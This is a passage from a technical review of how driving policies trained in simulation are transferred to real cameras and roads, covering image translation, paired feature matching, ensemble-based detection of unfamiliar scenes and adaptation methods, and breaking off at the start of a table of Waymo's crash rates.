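A simulator can supply the correct steering for any position on a road with almost no effort, but its images look different from a real camera's. Developers have two main ways to transfer a policy between simulated and real images. They can train a network to redraw images from one domain in the style of the other, which doesn't require matching images of the same scene. Or they can collect matching pairs and train the policy's perception to compute the same features from a real image and its simulated counterpart. Collecting pairs takes more work, but the second method doesn't need a discriminator.

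### Translating images without pairs

In *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, Bewley, Rigley and colleagues (2018) at the British company Wayve trained a lane-following policy with steering labels only from simulation, then used it to drive a real car. They had about 60,000 simulated frames labelled with an autopilot's steering and 58,000 unlabelled real frames. No real frame was paired with a simulated one.

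Each domain has its own encoder *E* and decoder *G*, which turns features back into an image. To translate a simulated image, the system applies the simulator's encoder and then the real domain's decoder. Ideally, the road keeps its shape while the grass and tarmac look real. One controller computes the steering from the features of either encoder, so on the road the car needs only the real domain's encoder and the controller.

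Training lowers a weighted sum of seven losses:

- The reconstruction loss is the pixel difference between an image and the result of encoding and decoding it within its own domain.
- The cyclic reconstruction loss translates an image into the other domain and back, then measures how far the result is from the original. Researchers call this requirement cycle consistency.
- The adversarial loss relies on discriminators, which learn to output 1 for genuine images and 0 for translated ones. A translated image with output *D* costs (*D* − 1)², so raising *D* from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the cost from 0.49 to 0.01.
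- The perceptual loss compares an image with its translation using the features of a separate pretrained network. This encourages both to show the same things in the same places.
- The latent reconstruction loss encodes the translated image and compares its features with those of the original.
- The control loss is the difference between the controller's steering and the autopilot's. It applies only to simulated images, because only they have labels.
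- The cyclic control loss is the difference between the controller's steering for an image and for its translation, and it needs no labels.

For a simulated image *X*, the full cycle is

$$X_{\text{cycle}}=G_{\text{sim}}\Big(E_{\text{real}}\big(G_{\text{real}}(E_{\text{sim}}(X))\big)\Big)$$

and the cyclic reconstruction loss is the average absolute difference between *X* and *X*_cycle.

### How translation can erase or invent objects

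The adversarial loss rewards images that look typical of a domain, whether or not they show the right scene. Suppose parked cars appear in 40% of real frames but only 10% of simulated ones. If the translator keeps every car, the discriminator can use the difference in frequency to tell translated frames from original ones. To remove that difference, the translator has to add cars to some empty simulated roads and erase cars from some real ones. Label shift causes the same problem in feature alignment.

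Cycle consistency discourages the translator from erasing a car, because the car has to reappear when the image is translated back. But the loss compares only the original and final images, so the translator can still turn each car into a patch of footpath with a faint, distinctive texture. The return step can then restore the car from that texture, which keeps the loss low.

Image translation can be perfectly cycle-consistent and still lead to the wrong steering. For example, on a one-lane road with as many left bends as right ones, a translator could mirror every image. The mirrored images look typical, and mirroring twice restores the original, so the adversarial and cyclic losses are both low. But a real left bend then produces the features of a simulated right bend, and the car steers the wrong way. The control loss cannot reveal this error without real labels, but the perceptual loss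 can, because the original and its mirror image have objects in different places.

Newer image generators can also add objects that were not in the original image. In *Sim2Real Diffusion*, Samak, Samak and colleagues (2025) redrew camera frames using a diffusion model, which removes noise from an image in steps. With one step, the output was too noisy. With 30 steps, the model added a basketball, a hoop and players to images of an indoor test track. *Sim2real Image Translation Enables Viewpoint-Robust Policies from Fixed-Camera Datasets* (2026), a robotics paper, instead uses an adversarial translator with a segmentation-based loss to preserve the image's content. It suggests that a diffusion model's varied output is a disadvantage when the input image already determines the content.

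The harm from an erased object depends on when the translation happens. If a developer translates simulated frames for training and a car is erased, the policy is trained on an image of a clear road paired with a steering label for avoiding the car. If the vehicle translates live camera frames while driving, the policy chooses an action from an image that is missing the object.

### The road test

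Bewley and colleagues generated winding simulated roads with random curves, textures and trees, but kept the weather and time of day fixed. They disturbed the autopilot with correlated noise so the data included recoveries from off-centre positions. The real road was a private, one-lane track 250 metres long, and the car drove it at 10 kilometres per hour with no other traffic. The unlabelled real images came from the same track, so the test did not measure transfer to an unfamiliar road.

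The table compares the full method with simpler ones. Steering values range from −1 to 1. The balanced error gives equal weight to eight ranges of steering angle, so straight driving does not dominate it.

| Policy | Steering error | Balanced error | Metres per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always straight | 0.019 | 0.093 | 23 |
| Simulated images only | 0.265 | 0.272 | 9 |
| Live images translated to simulated style | 0.261 | 0.234 | 10 |
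| Training images translated to real style | 0.059 | 0.045 | 28 |
| Adversarial feature alignment | 0.032 | 0.071 | 15 |
| Full method | 0.081 | 0.087 | No intervention in 3,000 |

The full method drove 3 kilometres, or 12 laps, without help. The other policies needed so many interventions that the testers stopped each one after a single lap. Their figures are therefore rough, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Adversarial feature alignment did worse on the road than a car that never steered. Its settings may partly explain this, since Wulfmeier and colleagues had found the method very sensitive to them.

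A developer who chose a policy by open-loop error would have rejected the best one, the full method. A policy that never steers ranked first on plain steering error, and the full method ranked third on balanced error.

Bewley and colleagues also removed the losses one at a time. Without the cyclic reconstruction loss, the steering error on real recordings tripled, and without the adversarial loss it nearly doubled. Removing the cyclic control loss made little difference. When the steering task no longer influenced the translator's training, the error rose by half, which may help explain why the two policies with separately trained translators drove badly. But these are open-loop errors too, so they are weak evidence about which losses matter on the road.

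The team then tested the car on narrow residential streets in Cambridge, in sun, cloud and rain, with no other traffic. The car typically followed its lane unless the translation was wrong. In one kind of failure, the system translated a car into a footpath and the safety driver had to take over. The researchers give no distance or intervention count for these streets.

### Translating real images into simulated ones

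Yang, Liang and colleagues (2018) argue in *Real-to-Virtual Domain Unification for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* for translating real images into simulated ones, which only requires leaving details out. Translating simulated images into realistic ones requires inventing details, because a plain simulated street could correspond to many real ones with different shadows, shopfronts and skies.

The system trains a translator against a discriminator while training a second network to predict steering from the translated images. With an adversarial loss alone, the translator did not reliably preserve the information needed for steering. It also suffered mode collapse, producing nearly the same image for many different inputs. The steering loss counters both problems because a translator that drops the lane markings makes steering harder to predict.

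With CARLA as the simulator, the full method reduced the average error in steering angle on recordings from the company Udacity to 3.57, compared with 6.02 for an ordinary network. The error was 4.93 when the translator was trained without the steering loss. On recordings from another company, Comma.ai, the full method reduced the error only from 1.21 to 1.07.

Translation also made it possible to combine the two collections. Training a single network on the untranslated images from both raised its error on Udacity's recordings to 15.04, a clear case of negative transfer. The error was 3.81 when the network was trained on images translated into a common simulated style.

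Yang and colleagues' method needs recorded human steering for the real images, so it does not solve the problem that Bewley and colleagues addressed. It was also tested only on recordings. In the Wayve test, a policy that used translated live images and no real labels drove just 10 metres per intervention, so the direction of translation alone does not make a policy drive well.

Samak and colleagues provide some closed-loop evidence for translating real images into simulated ones. On a straight outdoor path, a small vehicle using their diffusion translator succeeded in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 7 for CycleGAN, a standard unpaired translator with cycle consistency. The diffusion model needed only ten simulator images for fine-tuning, while CycleGAN trained on 6,000. But the diffusion model processed about six frames a second instead of fifteen, which limits it to slow vehicles.

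### Learning to drive in a world of boxes

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses no realistic images while the policy learns to drive. Its simulator, Gigapixel, draws road users and obstacles as boxes, lane lines as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. This simplicity lets one GPU simulate about 50,000 driving steps per second, totaled across all cars.

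Training has three stages:

1. A small teacher policy learns by reinforcement learning from lists of objects and lane lines, over 25 billion steps.
2. A larger student policy learns to drive from Gigapixel's images, over 150 million steps. The student drives, and the teacher supplies the path for the next four seconds from each state the student reaches, as in DAgger.
3. The student's perception learns to handle real images, while its planning head stays frozen.

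The first two stages use self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the vehicles. The traffic therefore changes as the policy improves, and every car supplies training examples. To make the copies behave differently, the researchers randomly vary how much each one's reward depends on safety, comfort and progress. For testing, they fix these reward weights at a careful setting. Pedestrians and cyclists follow recordings throughout.

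The teacher reduces the training needed to learn from images. In a comparison with a small image network, the student reached a score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps than a policy trained by reinforcement learning alone. However, the teacher also receives the positions of road users hidden from the student's cameras. It may brake for a pedestrian behind a van, and the student cannot learn the reason from its images.

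Training uses some human data, because it takes the starting positions, goals and commands to turn left or right from recorded traffic, but it never uses human drivers' paths as targets.

### Matching features from paired images

For the third stage, Rowe and colleagues take real camera frames from NAVSIM, whose recordings include the positions of surrounding objects. Gigapixel redraws each scene as boxes, giving a real image and a simple drawing of the same moment. A frozen copy of the student processes the drawing, and a trainable copy processes the real image. Training lowers

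$$L=\big\|\tau_{\text{real}}-\tau_{\text{box}}\big\|_1+\lambda\,\big\|z_{\text{real}}-z_{\text{box}}\big\|_2^2$$

where τ is the planned path, *z* the features and λ a weight, set to 1. The version for the main closed-loop test used about 103,000 frames, and adaptation took roughly 12 hours on four graphics processors.

Each real image has its own target, so if the drawing contains everything relevant, training cannot match a braking scene with one that requires no braking, which can happen with a discriminator. Label shift does not harm the alignment either, because the two images in a pair always call for the same action. A pair also fixes the positions of other road users, which SCAL's vehicle state leaves out.

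### Scores on reconstructed roads

The main closed-loop test uses HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets in 3D and renders them from the simulated car's current position. It has four difficulty levels, with increasingly hostile traffic. The HUGSIM score is the fraction of the route completed multiplied by the average driving quality over time. Driving quality counts as zero whenever the car is in a collision or outside the drivable area.

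Rowe and colleagues tested two versions of a planner called DrivoR. The full version proposes 64 paths and picks one using a scorer, which they trained separately on NAVSIM scenes. The single-path version proposes only one. The table gives HUGSIM scores out of 100 over 345 scenarios.

| Policy | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, cloned from human driving | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
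| Full, cloned, with simulated recoveries | 64.8 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 25.8 | 38.1 |
| Full, self-play | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |
| Single-path, cloned | 60.3 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 25.8 | 20.7 |
| Single-path, self-play | 65.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 24.6 | 33.2 |

Self-play raised the full version's average from 35.7 to 38.5, with almost all of the gain coming from the medium tier. Adding simulated recoveries to the human data produced nearly the same average, so self-play may help mostly by providing practice at recovering from unusual positions. The single-path version gained much more.

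In the extreme tier, where other cars try to cause collisions, the full self-play policy scored 21.6 and its cloned counterpart 32.5. Rowe and colleagues inspected the runs and found that the cloned policy tends to drive fast, which happens to get it past the hostile cars, while the self-play policy gives way to them and often gets stuck. Across all tiers, the self-play policy collided at an average of 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the cloned policy, so a typical impact had about a seventh of the energy. This supports the view that the cloned policy's advantage comes from riskier driving. Still, a car that hostile drivers can easily trap has a real weakness, and average impact speed does not measure how often each policy crashed.

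Rowe and colleagues also varied the training of the single-path version.

| Training in the box world | Feature matching | Planning head | HUGSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play DAgger | Yes | Frozen | 33.2 |
| Self-play DAgger | No | Frozen | 18.5 |
| Self-play DAgger | No | Trained further | 15.8 |
| DAgger, student drives one car | Yes | Frozen | 30.1 |
| Behaviour cloning | Yes | Frozen | 18.6 |

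Without feature matching, the self-play policy scored below the 20.7 of the policy cloned directly from human driving, so most of what it had learned in the box world no longer helped. Letting the student practice driving mattered about as much, since cloning the teacher without that practice gave only 18.6. Adding self-play to ordinary DAgger raised the score by about three points. The effect of freezing the planning head is less certain because that comparison omits feature matching. No version uses a discriminator, so the results do not show whether adversarial alignment would have done worse.

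Results are similar on the newer version of NAVSIM, which tests each planner from the car's recorded position and then from artificially displaced ones. The full self-play policy scored lower than its cloned counterpart from recorded positions (77.8 against 80.9) but higher from displaced ones (63.5 against 59.4). We would expect this pattern if self-play mainly helps with state drift.

Both benchmarks use real imagery or scenes reconstructed from it, but neither involves driving a real car, so they do not test brakes, sensor delays or tyre grip.

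*TerraTransfer++* (2026) shortens the process by keeping the planning head from the original self-play policy, which learned from object positions. It then trains image encoders to produce the features that this head takes as input. Each training frame still needs a matching description of the scene.

### Paired translation on a miniature track

Pairs of simulated and real images can also be used to train an image translator. Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a miniature car, a 3.2 by 2.8 metre printed road mat and a simulated copy of both. They aligned 2,559 image pairs and trained a translator to reduce the pixel difference within each pair, without a discriminator.

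They compared the non-adversarial translator with two adversarial ones, pix2pix, which also uses paired images, and SimGAN, which does not. They measured quality by having a policy trained on real images drive in the simulator, not on the mat. With the non-adversarial translator, the policy's average distance from the ideal route fell from 28.0 to 13.1 centimetres, the best result of the three. That translator also trained on images with randomly altered colours and lighting, so the lack of a discriminator may not be the only reason it did best.

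On the mat, a network trained on real and translated images completed all four routes, while the same network trained only on real images completed two. The real recordings contained 75 right turns and 10 left turns, whereas the simulated laps covered every route equally, so the extra left turns may have helped as much as the translation. Testing on the mat a network trained on real and untranslated simulated images would separate the two effects.

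### A full-size van

*Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reduces simulated and real images to the same kind of map, which avoids both translation and feature matching. An existing segmentation network labels each image, and a geometric formula that assumes flat ground projects the labels onto a 20-by-20-metre top-down grid. The policy first learned by reinforcement learning in CARLA with perfect grids, then trained further with grids computed from simulated camera images.

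The policy outputs a desired speed and path curvature κ, which a separate controller converts into commands for the vehicle. For a wheelbase *L*, the steering angle of the front wheels is

$$\delta=\arctan(L\kappa)$$

On a bend with a radius of 20 metres, the simulated car needs a steering angle of 8.2 degrees, while the real van needs 10.4 degrees because its wheelbase is 3.67 metres rather than 2.875. A policy trained on the simulated car to output steering angles directly would therefore turn the van too little.

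The van, an electric Ford E-Transit, needed about 30 minutes of calibration and a five-minute drive to record the route, but no real-world training data. In tests on one day in Madison, Wisconsin, at no more than 15 kilometres per hour, it succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts at following a car, 16 of 20 at passing an obstacle and 15 of 20 at handling a stop sign. With so few attempts, the stop-sign result is consistent with a true success rate from about 50% to 90%.

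A second policy, trained with a simpler reward, used the same grid and controller but succeeded only 14, 5 and 2 times, so a shared representation is not enough if the policy has not learned the right behaviour. With both policies, the van also had a safety layer that could brake for nearby obstacles, which may have contributed to some successes.

In CARLA, the same transfer lowered the main policy's success rate from 57% to 27%. The original policy had a 20% success rate when given camera-based grids without further training, and the difference between 20% and 27% could be due to chance. In towns where it had not been trained, the policy's success rate was between 0 and 10% even with perfect grids. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish a gap in sensing and vehicle dynamics, which their method addresses, from a gap in road layout and task, which it does not. The van did better than the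 simulated car because its tasks were short and simple.

They also derive a limit on the reward lost in transfer. One of its terms is

$$\frac{2R\,d}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where *R* is the largest possible reward in one step, γ is the discount factor, and *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains assign to any set of observations. Total rewards between −*R*/(1 − γ) and *R*/(1 − γ) can never differ by more than 2*R*/(1 − γ), so the limit is informative only if *d* is below 1 − γ. With their γ of 0.98, grids from CARLA and from Madison would have to be almost indistinguishable, with *d* below 0.02.

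### What each method needs and leaves out

| Source | Needed from the real domain | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Bewley and colleagues | Unlabelled images | Lane following by a real car |
| Yang and colleagues | Images with recorded steering | Steering prediction on recordings |
| Rowe and colleagues | Images paired with object positions and maps | Driving in reconstructed scenes |
| Couto and colleagues | Aligned image pairs and human driving | Four routes on a miniature track |
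| Huang and colleagues | Calibration and a recorded route | Three low-speed tasks in a van |

All five methods also need the simulated task to resemble the real one. Wayve's simulator had to include parked cars before the policy could handle streets with them, because translating images of empty roads would not have taught it to steer around parked cars.

Simplified simulators leave out much of what makes some trips unusual. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that their boxes cannot represent debris, strange obstacles, weather or lighting. Feature matching may teach the policy to ignore these things. If a fallen branch is missing from the recording's list of objects, the drawing paired with the real image shows an empty road, and training pushes the image's features towards the drawing's.

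Feature matching can still help the policy handle the look of a wet street, but the box-world simulator has no slippery roads, so the policy never learned to slow down for them. A developer could add branches and reduced grip to the simulator, but someone would then have to identify the branches and estimate the grip in the real recordings to create the pairs.

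## Detecting unfamiliar scenes and adapting while driving

No developer can put every obstacle and road surface into a simulator, so a car will sometimes meet scenes that its training left out. If it could detect them, it might choose a more cautious path, hand over to a person or learn from what happens next. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) proposed an early method of this kind, Robust Imitative Planning (RIP), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*

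### Planning with several models

RIP trains an ensemble of networks with the same design, each starting from different random weights and training on a different random resample of the expert's drives. Given the current sensor data *x* and a possible path *y*, network *k* returns a likelihood *qₖ*(*y* | *x*) that the expert would drive that path.

On a familiar road, the recordings push all the networks towards similar likelihoods. If the recordings contain no roundabouts, nothing forces the networks to agree at one. Filos and colleagues therefore use disagreement about a path as a sign of an unfamiliar scene, and measure it as a variance:

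$$u(y)=\mathrm{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big]$$

To choose a path, RIP finds the lowest score that any network gives each candidate and takes the candidate for which this lowest score is highest:

$$y^*=\arg\max_y\Big[\min_k\log q_k(y\mid x)+\log p(G\mid y)\Big]$$

The last term favours paths that end near the navigation goal *G*. For example, a car might reach its first roundabout with two candidate paths that suit the goal equally well.

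| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest score | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Around the island | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

A car with only Model 1 would drive over the island. RIP goes around it, because 0.3 is higher than 0.1. The disagreement *u* is 0.90 for the straight path and 0.02 for the path around. Filos and colleagues also tested a milder version that averages the log-likelihoods, which is equivalent to comparing geometric means, and it would choose the straight path in this example.

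The full method searches over all possible paths by improving a candidate step by step while the car drives. Choosing from 64 stored paths was 20 times faster and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but it was of no use in unfamiliar ones.

### The CARNOVEL tests

Filos and colleagues built the CARNOVEL benchmark to test the method in CARLA. The policies learned from drives by CARLA's autopilot in a single town. The 27 test tasks included roundabouts, hills and turns at unusual angles, none of which occurred in training. Each task had ten trials. The table gives success rates as percentages.

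| Method | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIL | 65.7 | 5.5 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| Policy with privileged inputs | 2.9 | 65.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Single likelihood model | 74.3 | 47.1 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Ensemble, highest score | 68.6 | 50.9 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| RIP, average score | 84.3 | 64.5 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| RIP, lowest score | 87.1 | 62.7 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

RIP is best compared with the single model, because both score paths in the same way. RIP did better in all four groups of tasks. Relying on the most optimistic network in the ensemble gave about the same results as a single model, except at roundabouts, where it did worse, so using an ensemble was not enough by itself. The difference between RIP's two versions was mostly within the uncertainty of the tests.

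Even at its best, RIP failed in 29 of 50 trials at roundabouts. In the busy town it failed in more than a third, and a policy with privileged inputs did slightly better. Pessimism helps only if the search finds a good path and the ensemble scores it above the bad ones, which may not happen in a layout that none of the networks has trained on.

Filos and colleagues tested RIP as a warning system on 50 scenes that led to crashes, measuring the disagreement among its models four seconds before impact. This disagreement was a useful predictor of a crash, whereas the single model's likelihood was not. They plot overall accuracy, which does not separate missed crashes from false alarms.

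### Requesting demonstrations

AdaRIP, the adaptive version of the method, gets a path from an expert when the ensemble's disagreement about the chosen path exceeds a threshold. It then follows the expert's path and uses it to update the networks. Unlike DAgger, it needs the expert only in these cases.

Filos and colleagues tested AdaRIP on four of the tasks that were hardest for RIP, one from each group, with CARLA's autopilot as the expert. They gave it zero to three demonstrations per task, and success rose with the number of demonstrations. Three demonstrations are few, but each task is a single route, so the results do not show that a car that had learned one roundabout could drive through a different one.

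Filos and colleagues write that AdaRIP can adapt to any distribution shift, but they acknowledge that it uses demonstrations inefficiently and is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases older skills. They say that better methods for learning from a few examples could replace AdaRIP's update step without changing the rest of the method.

### Disagreement on real recordings

Later evidence from real traffic was much less encouraging about detecting unfamiliar scenes. *Shifts* (2021) adapted the averaging version of RIP to predict how other vehicles would move over the next five seconds, using recordings from the Russian company Yandex. The training drives were recorded in Moscow in dry weather, while the shifted test drives came from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and included rain and snow.

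The ensemble's average prediction error was 26% higher on the shifted drives, but its uncertainty was barely higher there than on the familiar ones. The usual measure of detection, AUROC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar scene receives a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. The models scored between 50.9% and 52.8%, and ensembles of five did no better than single models. *Shifts* suggests that the future was highly uncertain in all the scenes. For example, a driver approaching a junction without signalling may turn either way, whether in Moscow or Tel Aviv.

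The same uncertainty was much better at predicting errors. This can be measured by replacing the model's predictions with correct ones, starting with the most uncertain, and averaging the remaining error over every possible number of replacements. The result for one ensemble was 10.6 on a likelihood-based scale, whereas replacing predictions in random order would give about 33. For safety, knowing when a prediction is likely to be wrong may matter more than knowing whether the city is new.

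Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that being uncertain which answer to give is fundamentally different from detecting an unfamiliar input, since a network can answer confidently on an input unlike any it was trained on. They add that ensembles should get worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as familiar training data accumulate, because the networks become more alike. In a small experiment with a related method, detection did worsen as the training set grew.

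The evidence comes mainly from image classifiers, and the results are mixed. *probly* (2026) found that ensembles clearly outperformed a single network at spotting images unlike those in ImageNet. But the argument also applies to driving. A policy that handles dusk well should produce nearly the same output at dusk as at noon, so its output should not reveal the change. An ensemble that raises no alarm after an appearance shift may therefore be working well. The lack of an alarm is more worrying after a situation shift, because the networks may all be wrong.

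Better detectors may not need an ensemble. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, trained a small network to predict the second half of a vehicle's recent movement from the first half. The second half has already happened, so the car can check the prediction immediately. The detector computes how strongly the network's internal features would have to change to reduce the error, and treats a large value as a warning that the scene is unfamiliar. On the Yandex data it reached an AUROC of 71.0%.

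De Vita and colleagues also tested their detector on a reinforcement-learned policy in a simple traffic simulator. One second before a collision, it separated crashes from safe drives with an AUROC of 96% at both junctions and roundabouts. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres in that second, barely enough to stop on a dry road even if it brakes hard immediately. The detector needs only 3 or 4 milliseconds and leaves the original prediction model unchanged. However, when the researchers removed whole types of manoeuvre from the training drives in another dataset, the unfamiliar manoeuvres often produced smaller values than the familiar ones, so the meaning of a large value can depend on how well training went.

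### Learning from rewards during a drive

Two methods from November 2025 change a policy's behaviour without first testing whether the scene is unfamiliar. The in-context reinforcement learning method of Khurram and colleagues uses a large language model to choose once a second whether to speed up, slow down, keep going, or change lanes to the left or right. A separate planner carries out the choice. The prompt contains camera images, a written description of the road and nearby traffic, and a list of earlier actions with their rewards. The list grows during the drive, so the model can favour actions that earned higher rewards without any change to its weights.

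The model assigns the rewards that guide the next decision. In one example, it recommended accelerating on a wet road in fog and gave that decision a reward of 0.76 out of 1. If its judgement of safety is wrong, its record of experience will contain the same mistake. The prompt also describes the weather in words, so the experiments do not test whether a car could detect the weather.

Khurram and colleagues tested lane changes before a motorway junction in CARLA's Town06 and a left turn in Town05. Their safety score is 1 if the time to collision stays above a threshold, and falls towards 0 as the time drops further below it. The table compares the same language model with and without the in-context method.

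| Town and traffic | Clear, without | Clear, with | Severe weather, without | Severe weather, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town06, normal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Town06, double | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Town06, triple | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Town05, normal | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Town05, double | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Town05, triple | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

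The in-context version was at least as safe in every row. These figures give little support for Khurram and colleagues' conclusion that its benefits grow as the weather worsens. In Town06's heavy traffic, the gain was larger in clear weather, where the unadapted model was also much less safe than in storms. The method seems to have helped with dense traffic at least as much as with weather. It did not always beat simpler ways of using a language model. In Town05's severe weather and triple traffic, a model that criticised and revised its own decisions scored 0.90 for safety, compared with 0.86 for the in-context version.

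The tables don't show the spread between runs, so small differences are hard to interpret. Khurram and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how much experience the method needs or whether it can offer a performance guarantee. They argue that its main advantage is practical, since it needs neither retraining nor new data from every kind of weather.

### Practising deviations before deployment

*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents MPA, a method that does its learning before the car is in use and leaves the weights of the existing planner unchanged. MPA rotates, stretches or shortens the planner's paths, adds noise, and simulates the results in HUGSIM, the simulator of reconstructed streets in which Rowe and colleagues also tested their policy. The simulated images become less realistic as the car leaves the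 recorded path, so MPA discards drives that stray too far. Image quality was acceptable up to about 0.6 metres to the side.

These drives train two additions to the planner:

- The adapter learns corrections that turn the planner's original path into one that earned a high reward. Its training leaves out collisions.
- The value model estimates how a path will turn out over the next 1.25 seconds, based on progress, distance from the route, collisions and speeding. Its training includes collisions, so it has examples of what to avoid.

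On the road, the adapter generates 20 paths and the car follows the one with the highest estimated value. The choice depends on the current scene, but neither addition learns during the drive.

Lin and colleagues generated the training drives from scenes in Singapore. They tested MPA on 70 scenes in Boston and on ten scenes in which other vehicles behave dangerously. The table gives HUGSIM scores out of 100 for three camera-based planners.

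| Planner | Boston, original | Boston, with MPA | Dangerous traffic, original | Dangerous traffic, with MPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 22.2 | 60.9 | 4.5 | 70.4 |
| VAD | 29.3 | 61.2 | 16.0 | 74.7 |
| LTF | 41.9 | 57.0 | 24.2 | 56.3 |

Most of the improvement came from completing more of the route. In Boston, UniAD's route completion rose from 39% to 94%, while its collision-avoidance score rose only from 57 to 70. In dangerous traffic, LTF's collision-avoidance score fell from 81 to 72. Lin and colleagues point out that HUGSIM counts some near misses as collisions. A car that drives further also has more chances to hit something.

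The value model contributed more than the adapter in ordinary traffic. UniAD scored 60.9 in Boston with or without the adapter, and the other two planners scored about a point higher without it. In dangerous traffic, the adapter increased UniAD's route completion by about 20%, although this result comes from only ten scenes. The adapter could plausibly help there because unusual traffic requires paths that the original planner rarely proposes.

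MPA mainly addresses state drift, because its simulated drives show what happens when the planner deviates, but don't introduce new kinds of object or event. The original UniAD and VAD planners took about half a second per decision on the researchers' hardware, twice the simulator's quarter-second step, so a real car would need a faster version.

The four methods differ in when they learn and in what can change on the road.

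| Method | Learning before deployment | Change during a drive |
|---|---|---|
| RIP | Several networks from expert drives | Chooses a cautious path, with fixed weights |
| AdaRIP | The same networks | Updates weights from new demonstrations |
| In-context reinforcement learning | General language model | Adds actions and rewards to the prompt |
| MPA | Adapter and value model from simulated deviations | Chooses among 20 paths, with fixed weights |

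### The first encounter

Learning while driving may come too late if the first encounter with an unfamiliar scene is dangerous. The in-context method receives a reward only after it has chosen an action and makes its next decision one second later, so a serious collision would leave it no second attempt.

This objection is weaker against AdaRIP, because the expert takes over before the car follows its own uncertain path. That works if the alarm comes early enough and the expert is ready. In the CARLA tests, the expert was a program that could respond at once. Filos and colleagues tested their warning over four seconds, and a person who has been reading in the driver's seat might need most of that time just to understand the scene.

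Another risk of updating the weights is that the car then drives with an untested policy. Learning a roundabout, for example, could make it worse at ordinary junctions through forgetting. A developer could instead collect the demonstrations, retrain the policy centrally and test it before sending it to any car. The update would arrive later, but mistakes would be easier to catch. MPA already separates learning from driving in this way.

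### Agreement on the wrong path

An ensemble gives no warning when its members all make the same mistake. In the roundabout example, suppose Model 3 scores the straight path 0.6 instead of 0.1. The lowest score for that path becomes 0.6, so RIP chooses it and drives over the island, while the disagreement between the models falls to about 0.01. Adding more networks would not help if they all learned the same wrong rule.

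*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on engineering models, notes that ensemble disagreement involves no direct comparison with the training data. If the networks reach similar solutions, the estimated uncertainty is low even when their shared answer is wrong. This is a serious concern for driving because the networks usually all learn from the same recordings. If those recordings never show a car waiting at an obstruction, every network may favour driving on, like the CARLA policies that kept driving towards a blocked road.

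Filos and colleagues claim only that RIP can recover from some shifts, which is consistent with its failures at most roundabouts.

### False alarms and stopping

A detector that misses fewer unfamiliar scenes will usually raise more false alarms. Li and colleagues set several image detectors to accept 95% of familiar images, and on average the detectors missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. Suppose a driving detector had a 5% false-alarm rate and missed 60% of unfamiliar scenes, and 1% of scenes were unfamiliar. In 10,000 scenes it would raise 495 false alarms and 40 correct ones, so about one alarm in 13 would be correct. A person who receives that many false alarms may begin to respond less carefully.

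AdaRIP sets its threshold to keep missed detections at a chosen level, so the number of false alarms depends on the quality of the detector. With the near-random detection that *Shifts* measured, catching 90% of unfamiliar scenes would mean raising an alarm in almost 90% of familiar ones. Proponents reply that the car need not call for help at every unfamiliar scene, because RIP's cautious planning handles some of them without help. Filos and colleagues also suggest less cautious alternatives to using the lowest score, so that one network's unreasonably low scores cannot determine every plan.

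Caution also has drawbacks. Lin and colleagues' comparison included AD-MLP, a simple planner that uses the car's own motion and route commands but no camera images. In dangerous traffic, it had the best collision score of all the planners, 93.5, but completed only 4.9% of its route. Stopping is mostly a nuisance in a quiet car park, but on a level crossing or in a motorway lane it could cause a collision.

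Filos and colleagues propose handing control to a human driver or switching to a safe policy when uncertainty is high, and *Shifts* proposes extra caution or help from a remote operator. A safe policy would still have to determine where the car can stop, which may be hard in the scene that caused the uncertainty. Remote help also takes time, and robotaxis waiting for remote confirmation can block the road.

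## Robotaxis and driver assistance on public roads

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so they must handle unfamiliar scenes on their own or request advice from remote staff. They have driven far enough for a statistical comparison with human drivers, which strongly favours Waymo. Over the same period, they have passed stopped school buses, entered closed freeway lanes and blocked streets during a power cut. Much of the evidence on these failures comes from documents published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance system performs in poor visibility.

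### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives rates per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
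|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
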